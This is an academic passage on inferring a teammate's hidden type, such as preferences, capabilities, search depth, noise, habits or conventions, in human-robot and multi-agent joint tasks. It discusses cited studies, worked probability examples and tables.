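Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated nature reserve, where rangers choose patrols and poachers respond. Over 50 repetitions, it did about as well as or better than every method they compared it with, including choosing patrols at random and learning from poachers already in equilibrium with a fixed patrol. The simulated poachers followed the model's assumptions. The tests scored only the final patrol, but a partner who experiments during a joint task also bears any losses the experiments cause.

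### When a revealing situation is worth its cost

How much the observer needs to know depends on what she has to decide. Suppose the two people at the bench choose sides at the same time and complete a unit only if they take parts from different sides. In the original layout, she should go right and they succeed with probability 0.9 whichever type he is, so knowing his type would not improve her choice.

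Now suppose they will move to a bench where both sides are equally near. If she goes right, they succeed with probability 0.9 if he prefers the left and 0.2 if he prefers the right. If she goes left, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8. She should go right whenever her belief that he prefers the left is above 3/7, or about 0.43. A belief of 0.82 and complete certainty therefore lead to the same action, and the first few observations do most of the work:

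| What she knows before choosing | Chance of completing the unit |
|---|---|
| Only the prior of 0.5 | 0.55 |
| One choice at equal distances | 0.75 |
| Two choices at equal distances | 0.76 |
| His type | 0.85 |

She could test her partner's preference before they move by making the distances equal for one unit at the old bench. That unit would succeed with probability 0.55 instead of 0.9, an expected loss of 0.35 units. Some tests lose less. The dishwasher robot, for example, lost nothing by starting with a bowl, and it learned which item the person valued more.

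If she can change sides at any time at the new bench, the test isn't worth running. She would learn the same things from his first choices there, so testing early only keeps her one observation ahead. Over a series of units, the total benefit is the difference between her chance of success with all those observations and with none. That is at most 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30, which is less than she gives up by testing.

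The answer changes if she has to commit to one side for a whole batch, perhaps because her tools are hard to move. She completes 0.55 of the units on average without the test and 0.75 with it, a gain of 0.20 per unit. The test is then worth running if the batch has at least two units.

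## Telling preference from ability, habit and error

The tests at the bench assumed that the partner's choices came from his preferences plus a known amount of randomness. If he still takes parts from the left when both sides are equally near, he may like that side, have a stiff shoulder, misjudge which parts fit, or be doing what he did with his last colleague. The observer should respond differently in each case. She might go along with a preference, but she would have to work around a stiff shoulder and could point out a mistake.

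### A partner who cannot do it

Harsanyi's model gives the same type to a worker who cannot build in order B and one who detests it. In practice, a large enough reward can change the choice of the worker who detests it, but not of the one who can't do it. Suppose that β is 1 and the partner takes the left-hand part with probability 0.9 because he values it 2.20 points more than the right-hand one. If the right-hand part now earns him 5 extra points, he should take it with probability 0.94. A partner who can't reach it will still go left, so seeing him go left once after this offer multiplies the odds that he is unable to reach it by about 17. An offer can't rule out a dislike strong enough to outweigh it.

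*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) defines a partner's capabilities as what determines which actions he can take. His preferences help explain which of those actions he chooses. In the paper's model, a type is a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as being able to pick things up in the kitchen. If the partner attempts something without the necessary capability, nothing happens.

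After each shared task, the robot draws 500 candidate lists of capabilities at random, plans the task under each one, and keeps those whose plans resemble what the team did. If 30 of 40 kept lists include a certain capability, the robot gives that capability a probability of 0.75. This method approximates Bayes' rule when the likelihood is too hard to calculate. For the next task, the robot computes the best joint plan using the capabilities with a probability above 0.5, rather than searching for an equilibrium, and then carries out its own part.

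In a simulated flat, the estimates of 20 capabilities were almost free of errors after five tasks. One simulated partner, who could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom, had to correct about 75 per cent of the robot's actions at first and below 5 per cent later.

However, the robot already knew its partner's preferences, for example that he liked to handle the plates himself. If it had been wrong about them, it could have mistaken a dislike for an inability, because a partner who hates tidying the bedroom may behave just like one who can't work there.

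The method did less well in a version of Overcooked with ten capabilities. After five tasks with simulated partners, it was still wrong about roughly two of the ten. It assigned fewer impossible actions, but two of the three kinds of partner corrected it about as often as before. Many ways of sharing the cooking earn similar scores, so a partner's capabilities aren't enough to predict which one he will choose.

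Fifteen people then played 15 games each with some actions forbidden. They often departed from the single plan the robot expected, so the researchers also tried comparing their behaviour with up to 50 varied plans for each candidate list. This reduced the share of capabilities the robot got wrong from 0.49 to 0.29 for players who couldn't handle vegetables, from 0.75 to 0.39 for those who couldn't chop or deliver, and from 0.46 to 0.27 for those who couldn't handle plates or deliver. But for the first and last groups, the improved method was hardly better than assuming that everyone could do everything, which would have scored 0.30 because each of those restrictions removes three of the ten capabilities.

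### A partner who cannot see far enough ahead

*Decentralized Inference via Capability Type Structures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Jin, Hong and colleagues, 2023) studies partners who differ in computing ability. In its experiments, a player's type is the number of steps ahead it can search.

In one test, two players take turns moving the same figure. Coins worth 100 points each lie behind a wall of fire that costs 2 points per step. A player who looks 20 steps ahead goes through the fire, but one who looks only 2 steps ahead turns back because they see the fire and not the coins. Two far-sighted players earned 1,490 points. A far-sighted player paired with a short-sighted one earned −20, because the first kept moving the figure into the fire and the second kept moving it out. Both players wanted the coins equally, but an observer who considered only preferences would conclude that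 the short-sighted player cared more about avoiding the fire than about getting the coins.

To infer the depth, the observer works out the best moves at each depth. If the partner's move is one of m moves tied for best at some depth, she multiplies that depth's weight by 1/m, and otherwise by 0. Suppose depths of 2, 4 and 6 start out equally likely, and the partner makes a move that is one of two best moves at depth 2, the only best move at depth 4, and not a best move at depth 6. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the probabilities are 1/3, 2/3 and 0.

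An observer can't do this for search depths beyond her own, because she can't carry out the search. So her belief covers only partners no stronger than she is, and she treats a stronger partner as her equal. This limit also avoids Harsanyi's regress of beliefs about beliefs. A stronger player can work out what a weaker one believes by deleting from her own belief the depths the weaker one can't consider.

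The experiments used a softer update that allows for noise, so the far-sighted player recognised the problem after a single step into the fire and then stayed on the safe side with the partner, for a total of −2. To check whether the partner was short-sighted, one could put a coin directly behind a single burning square. A player who looks two steps ahead would get the coin, but one who hated fire that much would not.

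The evidence from a harder game is weak. In cooperative checkers, teams whose stronger player inferred the partner's depth played against teams whose stronger player didn't. The teams that used inference won more games than they lost, by a margin of 3.3 per cent of the 960 games. Unless many games were drawn, chance could easily produce a margin of that size. All the players had the same reward function, so Jin and colleagues assume away differences in preference, whereas Tisnikar and colleagues assume that the robot knows them. Neither method therefore needs to distinguish between the two explanations, and Tisnikar and colleagues leave estimating both together to future work.

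### Weak preferences and random errors

Under softmax choice, behaviour depends on β multiplied by the difference in value. A partner who goes left 73 per cent of the time may have a moderate preference and choose fairly carefully, or have a stronger preference and choose carelessly. The observer can separate these cases by adding a known bonus for going right and seeing how sharply the partner's choices respond. The table shows the probability that the partner still goes left.

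| Value of left over right, and β | No bonus | 1 point for going right | 3 points for going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, β = 10 | 0.73 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| 1, β = 1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 2, β = 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

The bonus at which he is equally likely to go either way measures his preference, and how sharply his choices change around that point measures his consistency. Watching more repetitions of the original choice would not help her distinguish the three partners, because all of them would go left 73 per cent of the time.

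### Errors that follow a pattern

This method works if errors are random and become rarer as the stakes rise. But people also make systematic errors, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never distinguish these errors from preferences. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that policy, so even perfect knowledge of π does not narrow down R.

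A partner who always goes left may like the left and choose what he likes, or like the right and always choose what he likes least. He may also have no preference and a planner that sends him left regardless of what he wants. Rearranging the bench doesn't distinguish these explanations, because each can be extended to fit whatever he does in any layout. This problem is therefore worse than the non-identifiability at the original bench, which a change of layout could resolve.

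Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour can't distinguish what they want from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function as the measure of simplicity. For a planner p and a reward function R, the reversed planner −p is defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Pairing −p with −R then gives exactly the same behaviour as pairing p with R, and the reversed pair takes only a few extra symbols to describe.

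Choosing the simplest explanation may even favour absurd ones. One absurd explanation gives the person a reward of 1 only for the actions he actually takes, and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This explanation is little longer than a description of his behaviour, and no explanation can be much shorter than that description. A realistic explanation would also have to specify the person's biases. For example, experiments have found that irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make the true explanation more complex than the absurd ones, but they don't prove it. Their results also depend on using a computer language that can express operations such as reversing a planner briefly.

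They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions. These concern what people want or how they reason, and she can't learn them from behaviour. By definition, both partners in a joint task want it done, which gives her one such assumption. It rules out a partner who wants the shelf to collapse but plans so badly that he builds it, but not one who plans well for the shared goal and badly for his own preferences. The observer must therefore also assume that her partner pursues both with about the same competence.

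A natural test for a mistake is to point it out. If the partner goes left because he wrongly thinks the right-hand parts don't fit, he should change sides when she shows him that they do. This test assumes that his new choice is closer to what he wants, which is usually reasonable for matters of fact but less so for matters of judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for one side.

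### Estimating preferences and errors together

With enough assumptions, a researcher can estimate both at once. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, do this for three language models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. A preference type consists of weights on the model's own payoff, its partner's payoff, the gap between them and an environmental outcome. Five further parameters describe how the model makes decisions:

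- β, how closely its choices follow the calculated values;
- δ, how much it values later rounds;
- ω, how often it considers only the current round;
- b, its tendency to repeat its last action;
- ε, how often it chooses completely at random.

The probability of choosing action a is

P(a) = (1 − ε) · [(1 − ω) · p_full(a) + ω · p_one(a)] + ε/n,

where n is the number of actions, and p_full and p_one are softmax choices based on all remaining rounds and on the current round only. The researchers use Bayes' rule to estimate the weights and the other parameters jointly from all the recorded choices. The partner follows a fixed rule that the prompt discloses, so the model's best plan is a best response and the researchers don't need to compute an equilibrium. Disclosing the rule also removes the uncertainty about what the model expects its partner to do.

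The models played three games lasting one to five rounds. In a public goods game, each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but more than one to the pair. In a collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they kept if they contribute too little in total. In the third game, the players draw on a shared resource that can run out.

Each game had 500 scenarios with different lengths, payoffs, environmental stakes and partner rules. This variety helps distinguish between possible explanations for a low contribution, such as little concern for the partner or a failure to think ahead. Only the second depends on how many rounds are left. The models also played 100 of the scenarios ten times each, which shows how much their choices vary when the scenario stays the same.

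The researchers gave the models 24 sets of instructions about what to value. For the 23 with a definite target, the inferred weights broadly followed the instructions, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 in the three games. Intermediate weights were harder to tell apart. The estimates averaged 0.47 when the instructions implied a weight of 1/3 on money and 0.48 when they implied 1/2.

The joint model predicted choices in new scenarios better than a model that took the instructions as the true preferences and estimated only the decision parameters. It also did better than one that estimated preferences but assumed nearly perfect decisions. This is good evidence that estimating both improves prediction, but not that each estimate measures what it is meant to measure. Models told to care only about the environment had an average estimated environmental weight of 0.88 in the public goods game,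 0.99 in the collective-risk game and 0.42 in the resource game. They may have followed the instruction less closely in the resource game, or they may have misjudged how their choices would affect the resource, which could lower the estimated weight even if they were following the instruction.

Without instructions about what to value, the models weighted their own and their partner's payoffs about equally in separate one-off choice tests, but gave their partner's payoffs almost no weight in the games. Poor planning can't fully explain this difference, because it remained in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan for.

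Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. Their priors favour agents that plan ahead and choose well, a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable. The games are also social dilemmas, where a player can gain at the partner's expense, rather than joint tasks.

### Habits and conventions

The parameter b represents the simplest kind of habit. Suppose the partner has no preference but repeats his last choice with probability 0.9, which corresponds to a b of about 2.20. If he starts on the left, he will probably stay there for several units, much like someone who prefers the left. But if the left-hand parts run out for one unit and he has to go right, a partner who prefers the left will return to it on the next unit with probability 0.9, while one with the habit will do so with probability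 0.1. His next choice therefore shifts the odds between preference and habit by a factor of nine, toward preference if he returns to the left and toward habit if he stays on the right. When Abels and colleagues compared their model with one that assumed nearly perfect decisions, they removed b along with the other decision parameters, so the comparison doesn't show how much repetition alone mattered.

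A habit may also come from working with earlier partners. The partner may go left because his last colleague always worked on the right and he expects the observer to do the same. This is a convention, similar to the equilibrium in which Anna and Ben both use R whatever they prefer. Since a convention belongs to a pair of people and a preference to one person, the observer could watch him work with several colleagues who have different habits. If he changes sides to suit them, he is probably following conventions.

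If she has only one partner to watch, she could let him choose first and promise to take the other side. He then doesn't need to guess what she will do, so a convention no longer gives him a reason to go left. He may still go left for a while out of habit, so his later choices are more informative than his first.

Repeating a task unchanged is a poor way to tell preference from habit. Most of the people who refused to adapt to Nikolaidis and colleagues' table-carrying robot refused again the second time. They may have preferred their own way of turning the table, or they may have repeated what had worked.

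### Types that mix different partners

An observer who sorts partners by what they do may group together people who act for different reasons. The type "takes parts from the left" could include both people who like the left and people who can't reach the right. Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023) show in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* that the best response to such a type as a whole can be the worst response to each person in it.

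In their example, the owner of a pet boarding shop tries two ways of looking after cats. She gets good feedback from 600 of 1,000 customers with the first and 500 of 1,000 with the second, so she chooses the first. Then she separates kittens from adult cats and finds that the second is better for both. The totals in the paper could arise like this, with invented numbers for the two groups:

| | First way | Second way |
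|---|---|---|
| Adult cats | 560 of 800 (70%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Kittens | 40 of 200 (20%) | 180 of 600 (30%) |
| All cats | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |

The first way looks better because she mostly used it with adult cats, which are easier to please. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Xing and colleagues call it type confounding when it affects an agent that learns one response per type. The mixture of individuals the agent meets in training influences both which response it tries and how well that response works, so collecting more data in the same way doesn't help.

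The remedy is to work out the success rate for each kind of individual n and weight it by how common that kind is within the type θ:

P(success | response, θ) = Σ_n P(success | response, n) · P(n | θ).

In the table, 60 per cent of the cats are adults. Weighting the rates accordingly gives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.50 for the first way and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60 for the second, which reverses the ranking. The paper's method approximates this by reweighting the agent's experience with different individuals. It assumes that the agent can tell which individual it is dealing with, and that nothing else influences both its choice of response and the result.

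The observer could also avoid the problem by choosing her response to each partner at random while she is learning. If the ranking of responses then changes, the earlier ranking came from how she had matched responses to people. Even with random choice, one type could still contain people with different needs. To find out, she would have to split the type by another trait, such as whether a person can reach the right-hand parts, and check whether the best response differs between the groups.

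### Types or degrees

Sorting people into types also discards differences of degree. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, tested whether people think of others in terms of types. They used dictator games, in which one player chooses between two ways to divide payoffs and the other has no say. Each payoff was a random whole number from 1 to 5. Participants predicted the choices of programmed agents and of one another, and saw the actual choice after each prediction.

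In the Utility Bayesian Model, a type is a point in a continuous space. Its coordinates include the weights a chooser puts on his own payoff, on the other player's payoff, on being behind and on being ahead. The observer starts with a probability distribution over this space and updates it by Bayes' rule after every choice, with softmax as the likelihood. The observer doesn't need to find an equilibrium, because the other player makes no choices. The model matched participants' predictions better than non-Bayesian alternatives did, and better than over 15,000 models with discrete types.

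A list of types can mislead an observer when the partner's actual preference isn't on it. Suppose option A gives the chooser 4 and the other player 2, and option B gives them 3 and 5. A chooser who values the other player's payoff at a third of his own and doesn't care about inequality finds the options equally good, so he picks each half the time. Suppose the observer's list contains only a selfish type, with a weight of 0, and a generous type, with a weight of 1. If β is 1, she would expect the selfish type to choose A with probability 0.73 and the generous type with probability 0.12. After seeing ten choices of each option, she would favour the selfish type by about 530 to 1 and keep overestimating how often he picks A. To find out whether people really fall into two types, she could vary how much the other player gains for each point the chooser gives up. The points at which people switch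 from A to B would fall at two distinct values if there were two types, and would be spread out if people differed by degree.

Predictors' starting beliefs about choosers were only partly right. Predictors correctly expected self-interest to dominate, since most choosers put some weight on a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much on their own. But predictors also expected choosers to mind being behind more than being ahead, and the choosers' decisions showed that they minded being ahead more.

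The experiment supports using graded types to describe how people judge one another's generosity, but it gives much less guidance about joint tasks. The chooser's preferences concern who gets how much, not the order, method or division of work. He also doesn't need to guess what the other player will do, so the observer can interpret his choice without knowing what he expected. To interpret the shelf worker's choices, she would need to know what the worker expected.

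Stanley and colleagues had too few rounds of these simple games to estimate two sources of error separately, so they use a single parameter for both how random a predictor thinks the chooser is and how random the predictor's own answers are.

Preferences about a joint task may also be partly discrete. Anna and Ben's types, for example, had a direction, L or R, and a strength. An observer could use a separate type for each thing a partner might want, with a continuous parameter for how much he wants it. Albrecht and Stone similarly gave each type its own adjustable parameters.
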